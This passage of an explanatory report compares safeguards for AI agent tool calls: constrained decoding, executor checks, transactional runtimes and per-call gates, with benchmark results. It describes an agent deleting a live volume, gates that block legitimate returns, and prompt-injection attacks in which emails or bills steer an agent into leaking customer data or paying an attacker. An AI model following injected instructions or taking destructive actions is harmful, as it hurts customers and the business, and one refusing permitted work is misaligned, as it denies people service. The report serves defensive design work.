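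Providers also handle unsupported rules differently, according to documentation from the company dottxt. OpenAI returns an error in strict mode. Anthropic's software kit removes the rule from the schema, adds it to the argument's description as text, and checks the response on the developer's own machine. Google's Gemini silently ignores the rule, so a developer who put a refund limit in a schema could wrongly believe the limit was in force.

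### Why the executor has to check again

Several of the shop's rules could not go in an ordinary schema, whatever the provider supported. `hold_refund` allows no more than the customer paid, which varies by order. If the developers set a fixed maximum of £500 in the schema, the model could still hold a £400 refund on a £30 order. Only the executor can look up the amount paid. It also has to check whether the order already has a refund on hold and, for `change_address`, whether the warehouse has started packing.

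The executor also has to check the rules that a schema can express, because the provider runs the decoder and the shop cannot inspect it. In October 2026 a user of the OpenAI Developer Community forum reported that background requests did not follow a strict schema, while the same requests worked normally in the foreground. One forum post is weak evidence of a fault, but the shop could not rule one out in advance. A call can also reach the executor without passing through the constrained decoder, for example if a programming error sends an old call twice or another program gains access to the executor.

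Where possible, the developers should have ordinary code supply an argument instead of the model. OpenAI's example is a refund tool in a program that already has a record of which order the customer selected. The tool can then be `submit_refund()`, with no arguments, and the code supplies the order number. The shop already handles the recipient of `draft_email` this way.

Constrained decoding saves the turns an agent would waste on malformed or forbidden calls, which can be a large benefit with a weak model. It isn't necessary for security if the executor checks everything.

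Blocking a tool in the decoder also hides the model's attempts to call it. If the decoder blocks `send_email`, the model writes something else, and there is no record of what it was about to do. If the executor refuses the call instead, the refusal goes into a log, and the model gets an error message that can explain why and suggest a draft. A series of refused calls would be a good warning if, for example, a malicious email had instructions for the agent to write to every customer. Developers who want that warning can leave the tool's name unconstrained and rely on the executor to refuse the call.

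### What the constraint does to accuracy

Nguyen and colleagues prove that masking can't make the correct answer less likely, as long as the grammar permits that answer and the prompt and the model's reasoning stay the same. Suppose the correct answer *Y* consists of *T* tokens. Constrained decoding divides the probability of each one by the matching *Z*, so

*P*_C(*Y*) = *P*(*Y*) / (*Z*₁ × *Z*₂ × … × *Z*_T) ≥ *P*(*Y*),

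because no *Z* is greater than 1. If the mask removes nothing along the way, every *Z* equals 1 and the probability doesn't change. If the grammar excludes the correct answer, its probability falls to zero.

The PyTorch example is consistent with this proof. The correct function's probability rose slightly, from 19.21% to 20.12%, but a wrong function's probability rose far more and overtook it. The guarantee about the correct function therefore gives developers little assurance against wrong calls.

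Nguyen and colleagues also tested open models with between 1.7 and 32 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. On mathematics problems and word puzzles, constrained decoding matched or beat unconstrained decoding when both used the same prompt and output format. They did not test tool calls.

Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, found a much less reassuring result on 200 mathematics problems. Llama-3.1-8B answered 80.5% correctly when the prompt only asked for JSON, a common format for structured data, but 55.2% when the decoder enforced it. Qwen3-8B lost only 1.2 percentage points. The proof assumes that the reasoning stays fixed, but a forced format may stop a model from writing out its working first, which could explain Llama's loss. This suggests constraining only an agent's tool call and leaving the model free to reason before it.

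How much constrained function calling improves tool calls depends mostly on how often the model gets the format wrong. Lee, Song and colleagues tested four small models on RoTBench, a benchmark with 105 test cases and 568 tools. Forcing valid tool names and a valid format raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy at choosing the right tool from 49.5% to 78.1%, mainly by removing format errors.

Maninger and colleagues found a similar benefit when models wrote code for web requests. Their constraints eliminated illegal addresses, methods and arguments. Without the constraints, the open models wrote only 13% of complete requests correctly on average. The constraints raised correctness by an average of 209% in relative terms.

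*Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) reports the same pattern for diffusion language models, which do not have to write from left to right. One such model, Dream-7B, scored 63.9% on a function-calling test when it always took the most probable token but 22.3% when it sampled at random, largely because far more of its output broke the required format. Constrained decoding recovered most of that loss.

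Enforcing a schema does little for accuracy when a model already writes valid calls. Verma tested models on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which checks whether a call names the expected function and arguments. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B already wrote valid calls every time, and enforcement left their accuracy unchanged at 55.5% for Llama and 54.5% for Mistral. For Qwen3-8B, enforcement raised the share of valid calls from 84.5% to 100%, but accuracy rose only from 52.0% to 57.5%. Verma thinks the improvement probably came from calls that were already right in substance but that the checking software couldn't read.

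An agent restricted to the list can still call the wrong permitted tool, or call the right tool with the wrong arguments. *Brief Is Better* (2026) describes a test that forced models to choose a function name from the valid candidates, which stopped them from inventing functions. When they answered without reasoning first, however, a model with 1.5 billion parameters still chose the wrong valid function in 24.5% of cases, and one with 7 billion in 9.5%.

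### Whether the model can still decline

The most detailed study of abstention is Lee's *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026). Lee took 200 requests from MetaTool, a benchmark for choosing tools, and gave each to the model twice, once with ten tools that included the right one and once with ten that did not. The grammar let the model decline in both versions by answering "None", which was the right answer in the second.

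Lee tested three Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, in English and Korean, in 36,000 requests altogether. The table compares constrained decoding with free generation, in percentage points of accuracy:

| Model | Language | Declining when no tool fits | Choosing the right tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | English | −29.5 | +17.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Korean | −0.5 | +20.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | English | −26.5 | +11.2 |
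| Qwen3-1.7B | Korean | −24.5 | +10.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | English | −8.8 | +59.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | Korean | +1.5 | +62.7 |

The models got better at choosing a tool, but in four of the six cases they got clearly worse at declining. In the other two, the change in declining was too small to distinguish from zero. Average accuracy over both kinds of request rose by 7.7 points, so a developer who looked only at the overall score would see an improvement.

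The mask caused only part of this change. Under free generation the models could write up to 256 tokens, while the constrained models had to answer on one line. Lee therefore added a third condition, in which the models wrote without a mask but had to stop at the end of the first line. For the largest model in English, stopping early accounted for 53.7 of the 59.6 points gained in choosing tools, and the mask accounted for 5.9. The mask caused the entire loss in abstention accuracy. For the smallest model in Korean, stopping early lowered abstention accuracy by 20.0 points and the mask raised it by 19.5, so comparing only free and constrained generation would have shown almost no change.

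The mask turned 698 wrong answers on the abstention requests into correct ones. In 545 of these, the unmasked answer had been unreadable. Lee concludes that the constraint repairs output but does not improve judgment.

These losses are probably consistent with Nguyen and colleagues' proof, even though the grammar always allowed "None", because a model could also decline in other ways. Lee's scoring accepted a longer sentence containing the word, as long as no tool's name came before it. The grammar accepted only the bare word, so when a model was about to begin such a sentence, the mask blocked its first token and some of that probability went to tools. In an analysis that Lee labels exploratory, the mask's effect on an item varied with the amount of probability it removed from the first token only when that amount exceeded about 48%.

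Lee, Song and colleagues found mixed results on the same benchmark. Constrained decoding reduced Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy at recognising that no tool fitted from 83.6% to 60.9%. They suspect that a list of tool names makes the model more likely to pick one. But Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy barely changed, and two Llama models improved, from 43.6% to 72.3% and from 53.5% to 66.2%. Replacing the tools' names with ones the model tended to generate raised the constrained Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy to 74.5%, so developers may be able to recover part of the loss by choosing names familiar to the model.

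A badly placed constraint can also stop a model from calling any tool. Lee describes a 2026 study by Fangzheng Li, Aimin Zhang and Chen Lv in which a schema did this to every open model they tested. The models begin a call with an angle bracket, which the grammar built from the schema never allowed.

An unnecessary call is less serious than it would be with irreversible tools, because the shop's staff can delete an unwanted draft or cancel a refund hold. Failing to decline can still do harm, because a request to delete customer data reaches a person only when the agent declines it. If the agent adds a note to the order instead, the data isn't deleted and the mistake may go unnoticed.

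### Evidence from larger models

These studies tested models that are small by current standards. Lee's largest model has 4 billion parameters, and most of the others have 8 billion or fewer. Maninger and colleagues tested models with up to 70 billion, but they could not apply their constraints to OpenAI's GPT-4o because researchers have no access to its decoder. None of the studies measured how constrained decoding affects a frontier model's ability to decline. Anyone with API access could run a version of this test by giving a model the same requests with strict mode on and off.

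It is unclear how abstention loss varies with model size. In English, the loss Lee measured fell from 29.5 points in the smallest model to 8.8 in the largest, but in Korean the middle model did worst. Factors other than size also matter. Verma tested three models of similar size and found that, when no function applied, Qwen3-8B declined 91.5% of the time and Mistral-7B only 46.0%, the highest and lowest rates of the three.

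Even without any constraint, larger models also make mistakes about when to decline. On the MetaTool test of whether a model recognises that no tool fits, Lee, Song and colleagues measured scores of 76.3% for GPT-4.1-mini, 84.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 89.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Those models date from 2025, and current ones may well do better.

The effects are probably smaller in stronger models. If a model almost never writes a malformed or unlisted call, the mask removes almost nothing, and by Nguyen and colleagues' formula the probabilities barely change. This reasoning doesn't hold if developers show the model a tool and then block it, as they can with `allowed_tools`. A strong model may correctly give a high probability to `send_email` because it is the best tool for the job, and the decoder then has to move much of that probability elsewhere. It is safer to leave excluded tools out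 of the descriptions as well.

A model of any size can still make a permitted call that is wrong. Suppose the agent calls `change_address` with a well-formed address that belongs to a different customer. The tool is on the list, the arguments match the schema and the warehouse hasn't started packing, so the executor runs the call. Staff can restore the right address only because the developers built and tested an undo for that tool. If the developers had put `delete_customer` on the list under the name `archive_customer`, the decoder and the executor would have allowed every deletion.

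## The case for delaying or undoing effects at run time

The shop's agent cannot send an email or pay a refund itself, because those actions can't be undone. Supporters of a second approach would give the agent `send_email` and `issue_refund`, and put software called a runtime between the agent and its tools to control when each effect becomes final. The runtime takes over the executor's job.

The argument for a runtime is strongest for jobs with several steps. If an agent books a flight and then can't find a hotel, the traveller has a flight but nowhere to stay, even though nothing was wrong with the flight booking. Restricting the agent to reversible tools means the flight can be cancelled, but a person still has to notice the problem and cancel it. A runtime can cancel the flight as soon as the hotel booking fails.

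The idea comes from database transactions, which take effect completely or not at all. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) applies this rule to an agent's whole task. The task commits only if its result meets the required conditions; otherwise, the system rolls back the task's effects or compensates for them. In SagaLLM (2025), an early system of this kind by Edward Chang and Longling Geng, a language model plans a task and pairs each operation with one that compensates for it.

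### How Atomix settles effects

Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, describe a runtime that treats tools differently according to what an undo could achieve. Developers write an adapter for each tool, a short piece of code that tells Atomix what the tool reads and changes, which class its effects belong to and how to compensate for them. There are three main classes:

| Class | Examples | When the agent calls the tool | If the transaction commits | If it aborts |
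|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Database writes, refundable bookings | Runs at once | The effect stands | Atomix runs the compensation |
| Bufferable | Local file writes, data in memory | Waits | Runs | Never runs |
| Irreversible-gated | Emails, money transfers | Waits | Runs | Never runs |

Atomix's reversible class is broader than exact reversibility. It includes a hotel booking with a cancellation fee, which is only compensable.

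Mohammadi and colleagues use the example of an agent that books a holiday:

1. Atomix opens a transaction. The agent reserves a flight, a hotel and a car, and each reservation goes through at once, so the agent gets real confirmations from the providers.
2. The agent calls `send_email` to confirm the trip to the customer. Atomix holds the call and tells the agent that the email is queued.
3. Once every call has returned, the program that coordinates the agent's work seals the transaction. Nothing more can join it, and a late addition makes Atomix abort.
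4. If the transaction passes its final checks, Atomix commits it. The reservations become final and the email goes out.
5. If a reservation or a check fails, Atomix aborts. It cancels the existing reservations in reverse order and discards the email.

The customer therefore never gets a confirmation for a trip that fell through, although they may owe the hotel a fee.

One of the final checks is for unfinished work by other agents. Atomix numbers transactions in order. Write *e*(*T*) for the highest number recorded in transaction *T*, and *R*(*T*) for everything *T* read or changed, such as a particular order. For each item *r*, frontier(*r*) is a number that the coordinating program raises to *e* only when all transactions on *r* numbered below *e* have finished. *T* can commit only when

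frontier(*r*) ≥ *e*(*T*) for every *r* in *R*(*T*).

Atomix also aborts and retries a transaction if another transaction has since changed something it read. Such a conflict can arise when one agent is cancelling an order while another changes its delivery address. In a test with four agents, Mohammadi and colleagues found about five conflicts per run without transactions and none in 100 runs with Atomix. Atomix can prevent conflicts only among the agents it controls, so staff who edit an order directly can still cause them.

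### How well Atomix recovers

Mohammadi and colleagues tested recovery on τ-bench retail, a benchmark of customer service tasks, with the model GPT-4.1. They made tool calls fail at random, sometimes after the call had already taken effect. A run counted as a clean success only if the agent completed the task and left no duplicates, stray effects or failed compensations. The table shows the percentage of clean successes for Atomix and four of the seven alternatives:

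| Method | No faults (10 tasks) | 10% fault rate (30 tasks) | 30% fault rate (30 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomix | 60 | 73 | 57 |
| Checkpoint replay | 60 | 63 | 53 |
| Sagas | 60 | 37 | 7 |
| Try-confirm-cancel | 60 | 40 | 3 |
| No transactions | 50 | 27 | 0 |

The other three alternatives scored between 3% and 7% at the highest fault rate. Checkpoint replay, which restores the workflow's saved state and runs it again, had 16 clean successes to Atomix's 17, a statistical tie. The two were also statistically tied in a larger comparison of 114 runs at the 10% fault rate.

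These fault rates are deliberately high, and the results depend on the pattern of faults. When faults came in bursts, at an overall rate of about 12%, Atomix succeeded in 67% of runs and an agent without transactions succeeded in 60%. Mohammadi and colleagues wrote their own versions of the alternatives, so the results compare methods rather than finished products.

Atomix's advantage over checkpoint replay is clearer for irreversible effects. In another test, the agent queued an email in a transaction that then had to abort, for example because a tool failed or timed out. Atomix released none of 500 such emails, and it sent all 500 emails from transactions that should have committed. Checkpoint replay wrongly released 200 emails because rerunning the workflow resent them. Sagas released 400 because they can only compensate after an email has been sent.

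Two other methods also released none, including try-confirm-cancel, in which a tool makes a tentative change and then confirms or cancels it. Both methods needed more code per tool than Atomix, but the result suggests that holding the email matters more than the rest of Atomix's design.

### Staging a whole task

Because Atomix runs reversible calls immediately, outsiders can see a booking that it later cancels. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a runtime that holds back more. File changes go into a separate copy of the workspace, which looks like the real one to the agent. Emails and other outgoing actions go into an outbox. When the task ends, Cordon checks the file changes and outgoing actions together, then either applies the changes and releases the actions or discards both.

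A list of reversible tools has to exclude a command shell, but delaying or undoing effects at run time makes a shell much safer to use. Cordon runs each command on a copy of the files and records what changed. It also blocks network access by default, which would have stopped the PocketOS agent's web request unless somebody had given the shell access to Railway.

Chen, Dong and colleagues tested rollback on five scripted tasks in which an agent's step went wrong, with three trials of each. Cordon left no unwanted changes, and the task could resume in all 15 trials. The median rollback took about four milliseconds. They compared this with three ways of undoing changes in Git:

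- Git's restore and reset commands each left a median of 73 differences, mostly because they ignore files that Git does not track. The task could not resume in any trial.
- Resetting and then deleting untracked files left a median of zero differences, but the task could resume in only 12 of 15 trials. The failures came from a task that had changed file permissions, which Git did not fully restore.

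Checking the whole task also lets Cordon catch harm that is hard to see in a command. In one test, a routine cleanup command stayed inside a permitted folder but would have deleted many files. Cordon counted the staged deletions and discarded them because they exceeded a limit.

An unprotected agent carried out the harmful action in all 45 risky workflows tested. Cordon stopped it in all of them, while methods adapted from existing defences stopped it in 14. But the researchers built these workflows around the kinds of risk that Cordon checks for, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how well it handles risks they did not anticipate.

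Staging did not noticeably reduce the agent's performance on ordinary tasks. On τ-bench, the agent scored 87.5% without Cordon and 90.0% with it, a difference within normal variation. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, it scored 100% either way.

### Undoing a failed task from a log

*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a runtime that runs tool calls without delay and can undo them later. RAC logs every tool call. If a call fails, RAC first retries it and then looks for another tool that could do the same job. If neither works, it goes back through the log and compensates for every completed call, for example by calling `cancel_flight` for each `book_flight`. It then tells the model what it has undone.

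RAC takes these pairs of tools from the developer's settings or from a note in the tool's MCP description. If it finds neither, it prompts a language model to suggest a pair. If there is still no compensating tool, RAC treats the original tool as having no side effects. Perera and colleagues chose this rule because many harmless operations, such as printing text, have no opposite. But RAC would also treat an email tool with no "unsend" as harmless, which is the opposite of Waghmare and Sufi's cautious default.

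On customer service tasks from τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, RAC succeeded in 97% of airline tasks, 100% of retail tasks and 99% of telecom tasks. The same kind of agent without RAC scored 82%, 90% and 45%. SagaLLM did about as well as RAC, scoring 97% to 100%.

RAC and SagaLLM differed more when something went wrong that the task description had not mentioned. Perera and colleagues wrote three such tasks and ran each three times. In two of them, machines broke down during a scheduling job. RAC succeeded in all six of these runs, and SagaLLM succeeded in three. When the researchers removed the limits on one of these tasks, SagaLLM kept replanning and carried out about 34,000 unnecessary compensations before giving up. The researchers had to repair SagaLLM's published code to run it, so its original authors might have got better results.

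The third task tested rollback most directly. The agent had to book flights for three people, but the third booking always failed, so it had to cancel the other two. RAC did this in two of three runs with Gemini 2.5 Flash and in none of three with GPT-5.4. Three runs per model are too few to compare the models, but the failures show that a log and a list of compensating tools do not guarantee a clean rollback.

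### What a runtime needs from its adapters

A runtime can only control calls that pass through it, and an allowlist has the same weakness. Atomix cannot control a call that bypasses its adapters, and Cordon either rejects tools it cannot observe or records that they crossed its boundary.

The adapters also have to be right. In the email test, Mohammadi and colleagues deliberately labelled the email tool as reversible, and Atomix then released 300 of the 500 emails it should have held. In a separate test they made other mistakes in the adapters:

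| Mistake in the adapter | Result in 200 trials |
|---|---|
| Lists more data than the tool touches | No harm, but agents may wait unnecessarily |
| Lists less data than the tool touches | 66 conflicting changes |
| Gives the wrong class of effect | 17 irreversible effects released wrongly |
| Leaves out the compensation | 35 effects left in place, with an alert |

Even a correct compensation can fail when the runtime calls it. When Mohammadi and colleagues made compensations fail 30% of the time, 43 of 600 transactions left effects that had not been undone. Atomix correctly reported all 43, so an operator would at least know what to repair.

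A transaction with two irreversible effects can also fail halfway. Suppose the shop's agent has to pay a refund and email the customer to say so. Atomix holds both until commit and then releases them one after the other. If the email goes out and the payment then keeps failing, Atomix can't recall the email or force the payment. It records which effect went through and leaves the rest to a person. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that no runtime can fix this on its own, because the email and payment services would have to support a joint commit.

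### Lost confirmations and services without undo

It may not even be clear what a runtime has to undo. If a payment request times out, the payment may have failed, gone through or still be in progress. Trying again could charge the customer twice.

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 12 workflows with two small open models, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each workflow ran once normally and once with a fault, in which a call took effect but its confirmation was lost. The agents completed 83.5% of the normal runs. When they had completed the normal run, they recovered from the fault only 46.7% of the time. Simply retrying the call duplicated an effect in 53.3% of trials. Commercial models showed a similar gap between ordinary success and recovery.

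The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a unique label on a request that lets the service recognise a repeat and ignore it. Only three of the 12 services in the test supported such keys. On those three, agents that could do the task always recovered without creating duplicates. Across all 12, adding keys reduced the share of trials with duplicates only from 53.3% to 45.4%.

Checking whether an action has happened before retrying it does not always prevent a duplicate. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution*, explain that a service can correctly report that an action has not happened while the earlier request is still on its way. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) concludes that if such a service also accepts no idempotency key, even perfect reasoning by the model cannot ensure that the action happens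 exactly once. The model can at most stop and report that it is unsure.

A runtime is therefore limited by the services it calls. Mraz, Şerban and colleagues (2027), in *Tracking State Footprints*, argue that most services were built for people, who make requests slowly and usually intend them. They want services to keep changes tentative until a client confirms them, or to provide a way to compensate for them. They also want services to declare whether each operation is reversible and, if so, what its inverse is. Programmers already have something close to this in Git, but fields such as supply chains and scheduling mostly lack it.

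Research on rollback is also at an early stage. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works related to agents that keep information between tasks and found that only 27 offered any way to roll back. That count includes systems that only correct an agent's own memory, so fewer than 27 can undo effects in the outside world. None of the 27 reported how often recovery succeeds. The survey doesn't cover every agent product, but it suggests that developers will find few runtimes with a measured record of recovery.

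### Mistakes that look like success

Atomix and RAC mainly respond to failed calls, but an agent's worst mistakes often involve calls that succeed. For example, the PocketOS agent's request to delete the volume succeeded. If an adapter had labelled that request irreversible, Atomix would have held it until the end of the task, then sent it if nothing else had gone wrong.

Prompt injection raises the same problem. If a malicious email causes the shop's agent to send the customer list to a stranger, every call may succeed, and the runtime will release the message on commit, after which it can't be undone.

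Atomix lets developers add a check before commit. In a test with 22 transactions that broke a task's rules, Atomix committed all 22 without such a check and none with it. Cordon's check of the whole task serves the same purpose. In both systems, safety depends on a check that can recognise a bad action, and the runtime provides more information for that check and time to stop the action.

Railway's 48-hour delay works differently because it leaves the decision to a person, who has two days to notice that a volume is about to be deleted. A runtime that commits as soon as a task ends may give people only seconds. Developers could make it wait longer, but then customers would wait longer for an email or a refund.

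### How a runtime differs from a list of reversible tools

Both approaches depend on people labelling each tool correctly and testing its undo. They differ in what happens next:

| Tool | With the list of reversible tools | With a runtime like Atomix |
|---|---|---|
| `change_address` | Runs at once, and staff can restore the old address later | Runs at once, and the runtime restores the old address if the job aborts |
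| `send_email` | A support worker sends the agent's draft | Waits for commit, then goes out |
| `issue_refund` | A finance clerk releases the money | Waits for commit, then pays |
| `delete_customer` | The privacy officer deletes the record | Waits for commit, then deletes the record for good |
| `run_sql` | An engineer runs the query | Needs an adapter that can work out what each query changes |

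The runtime saves staff a great deal of work, and it makes caution less restrictive. If a developer is unsure whether a tool is reversible and labels it irreversible, the agent loses that tool under the list, but under the runtime it can still use the tool with a delayed effect. The delay is a problem when the agent needs a real result to continue. For example, the agent cannot read a customer's reply to an email that the runtime has not sent.

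The list gives people longer to correct a mistake than Atomix does. Once Atomix commits a transaction, its effects are final. If a customer complains two days later, Atomix does not guarantee that the old address is still stored, as the list's design does.

The shop could use both by keeping its six permitted tools and running each job as a transaction. If the agent held a refund and then failed to add the note explaining it, the runtime would cancel the hold immediately. Staff would still send the emails and release the money, and they could still undo a mistake that the runtime had treated as a success.

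## The case for judging each call as it comes

The tool list and the runtime both rely on labels assigned to each tool in advance. A third approach adds a gate that checks each call just before it runs. Its supporters argue that an action's reversibility depends on the call's arguments and the state of the data, and that nobody knows both until the agent makes the call.

### Why a tool's name is not enough

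The same action can be harmless in one situation and destructive in another:

| Action | Little risk if | Serious risk if | What the gate has to look up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a delivery address | The warehouse has not packed the order | The parcel has shipped | The order's status |
| Reset a Git repository | All work is committed | Someone has uncommitted work | The repository's status |
| Push code to a repository | Only the team can read it | Anyone can read it | Who can read the destination |
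| Delete a storage volume | The volume is empty | It holds a live database | The volume's contents |

An existing gate checks for both Git problems. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a classifier, a model that reviews each call the company's coding agent makes. The classifier receives the repository's status before a Git command that could discard uncommitted work. Before a push, it checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted.

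When a list excludes or narrows a tool because of its worst case, a gate can keep the tool and refuse only the bad calls. The online shop's executor already does this with `change_address`, which it allows only before packing. The shop could also let the agent use `send_email` when the message is a fixed template with the customer's own tracking number, and send every other message to a support worker. Many customers would then get an answer immediately.

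Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, formalize this argument for leaks of private data. Their example is an email add-on whose code always sends whatever text the model writes. One version comes with instructions to fill in a fixed template, and another with instructions to copy a password into the message. The code is identical, so a reviewer who examines only the code can't reject the leaking version without also rejecting the safe one. A gate that checks the call just before the email goes out can see the actual text, what the agent has read and what the user asked for.

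The argument doesn't apply when a tool's code is enough to judge its calls. The shop's `draft_email`, for example, sends nothing outside the shop, whatever instructions the model is following.

### How POLAR looks for an undo

POLAR, the system that Kang and colleagues built, is a gate that judges reversibility. Someone who knows the domain first writes down how each tool that changes data relates to a possible undo. There are five kinds of relation, each with its own score:

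| Relation | Score |
|---|---|
| Another tool exactly reverses the action | *w* |
| The action is reversible while some condition holds | *w* if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
| Another tool compensates for the action at a loss | *w* × (1 − loss) |
| The action uses something up for good | 0 |
| The action affects outsiders, for example through an email | 0 |

The writer chooses a weight *w*, between 0 and 1, to express their confidence in the entry. They also choose a number for the loss, which represents costs such as a cancellation fee.

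When the agent proposes a call that would change something, POLAR takes four steps:

1. It rebuilds the current state from the database and the record of earlier calls.
2. It searches the relations for a sequence of actions that would undo what the agent proposes, starting with the last action.
3. It scores each step of that sequence and takes the lowest score as the score of the whole.
4. If it finds no sequence, or the score is below 0.80, it replaces the agent's message with a refusal.

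Suppose an agent proposes to change a passenger's seat and flight. Another tool can exactly reverse the seat change, with a weight of 0.95. The agent can compensate for the flight change only by paying a fee, with a weight of 0.9 and a loss of 0.2, so that step scores 0.9 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.72. The score of the whole sequence is

min(0.95, 0.72) = 0.72,

and POLAR refuses. It also reports the flight change as the reason, so a person can check the entry behind the refusal.

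If the writer had put the loss at 0.1, the flight change would have scored 0.81 and passed. A small change in the cutoff can also change the result. Kang and colleagues logged airline decisions for which POLAR had at least one possible undo to score. At least one undo passed in 100% of these decisions at a cutoff of 0.50, 36.6% at 0.80 and 17.6% at 0.85.

Taking the lowest score also means that losses aren't added together. Ten flight changes that each score 0.81 pass as easily as one, although the customer pays ten fees. Catching harm that builds up over many calls requires a gate that tracks the whole session.

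POLAR's verdict also depends less on the individual call than the case for gates suggests. Its relations describe tools, so the verdict still relies heavily on labels that a person wrote in advance. POLAR does not simulate the call or test the undo, so the recovery sequence it finds may not work.

### POLAR's results on customer-service tasks

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on the airline, retail and telecom tasks of τ²-bench with six models, attempting 150 runs for each combination of model and domain. The table shows how much POLAR changed the average reward, which runs from 0 to 1, compared with the same agent without a gate:

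| Model | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +0.11 | −0.10 | +0.04 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.18 | +0.03 | +0.05 |
| Nemotron-9B | +0.11 | −0.03 | −0.05 |
| Gemini Flash-Lite | +0.11 | −0.03 | 0.00 |
| gpt-oss-120B | −0.07 | −0.24 | +0.02 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.12 | −0.21 | −0.06 |

Reward rose by 0.11 to 0.18 on airline tasks for four models but fell for the two that had done best without POLAR. Only 8 of the 18 combinations improved. On retail tasks, gpt-oss-120B's score fell by more than half from 0.46. Many Gemini runs ended in errors. When Kang and colleagues compared only the runs that finished both with and without POLAR, Gemini's airline gain shrank to 0.07, which could be due to chance.

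These rewards don't measure how much harm POLAR prevented. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) explains that τ²-bench rewards an agent on an airline task only if the database ends in the state that the correct calls would produce and the agent has told the customer the required facts. There is no separate penalty for breaking the airline's policy. When the correct response is to refuse a request, an agent that does nothing leaves the database as it should be.

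This makes airline tasks easy to pass by doing nothing. On the older τ-bench, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of airline tasks but only 6% of retail tasks, according to *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025). A gate that only made a weak agent do less could therefore raise its airline score and lower its retail score, which is roughly the pattern in the table.

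One of Kang and colleagues' own experiments supports this explanation. They ran Qwen3-8B on airline tasks with every relation switched off except exact inverses. No airline tool has an exact inverse, so POLAR refused nearly every change the agent proposed. Reward rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 when POLAR could use all its relations. The search for ways to undo changes, which is the system's purpose, added no measurable reward.

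On retail tasks, POLAR often blocked returns and exchanges, which customers may well have wanted. It blocked 1,745 calls across all domains, and nobody checked which of them would have done harm. A better test would first label each call as harmful or legitimate, then count how many of each POLAR blocked.

### ToolFence: did the user authorise this?

A gate can also check whether the user authorised the call, as Li, Cao and Xiao (2026) propose in *ToolFence*. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay $100 to the company on a particular bill, but another document contains hidden instructions to pay an attacker's account instead. The attack uses the right tool and the right amount, so a list of permitted tools would not stop it.

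ToolFence works in three stages:

1. Before the agent reads any untrusted text, a separate model turns the user's request into permissions. Each one names a tool, says where its sensitive arguments must come from and limits how often the agent may use it. Here the recipient must come from the bill, and the agent may pay once.
2. Ordinary software compares every call with these permissions, without asking a model.
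3. If the agent needs a step that no permission covers, an isolated model decides whether to add one.

On AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injection attacks, ToolFence cut the attack success rate from 21.2% to 0% with the model Qwen3-max. Success on ordinary tasks fell from 66.3% to 64.3%. A defence that only narrowed the choice of tools let 1.5% of attacks through and lowered success on ordinary tasks to 48.3%.

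Most of the protection comes from checking arguments. When Li, Cao and Xiao removed those checks in a test of Llama-3.3-70B on another benchmark, the attack success rate rose from 5.1% to 24.0%. When they had a model judge every call, 7.0% of attacks succeeded and the process took twice as long as ToolFence.

ToolFence does much worse against attacks that unfold over many steps. With Qwen3-max, 29.4% of these attacks still succeeded, down from 76.3% without a defence. An attacker can spread instructions over several records until a harmful step looks necessary to the task. ToolFence also can't help if the user has already been fooled. In one test, the user's own request listed the attacker's account as a new landlord's, and ToolFence allowed the payment.

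Checking for authority and checking for reversibility can lead to opposite decisions. ToolFence allows an irreversible payment if the user asked for it, while POLAR refuses a return even if the customer wants it. An authority check also works only if the request is trustworthy. The shop's agent takes its requests from customers' emails, which anyone can write, so the developers would have to base the permissions on the order records instead.

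### What people do when a gate asks them

A gate can send doubtful calls to a person for approval, but people who get many of these requests tend to stop reading them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue. Claude Code originally asked users for approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

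Anthropic thinks that experienced users move from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary. The rise in interruptions supports this, since people who had stopped paying attention would probably interrupt less. But interruptions may have risen because experienced users take on harder tasks, which need more correction. The default setting also pushed new users towards approving each action, so part of the change may be people adjusting the settings to suit their preferences.

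The other reading is that review gets weaker. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Those who gave their agents more autonomy tended to approve actions without close review more often, and they did not report using more safeguards to compensate. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of practitioners, a third of respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests over time.

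Both readings are probably partly right, because people watch for different problems than a gate is built to stop. In Anthropic's data, people most often interrupted the agent to supply missing technical context or a correction. Among the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed, 65% stepped in when the agent misunderstood the task, but only 34% when it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Watching an agent is a good way to keep it on course, but is much less useful against something like the PocketOS deletion, which took nine seconds.

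### Better questions and automatic judges

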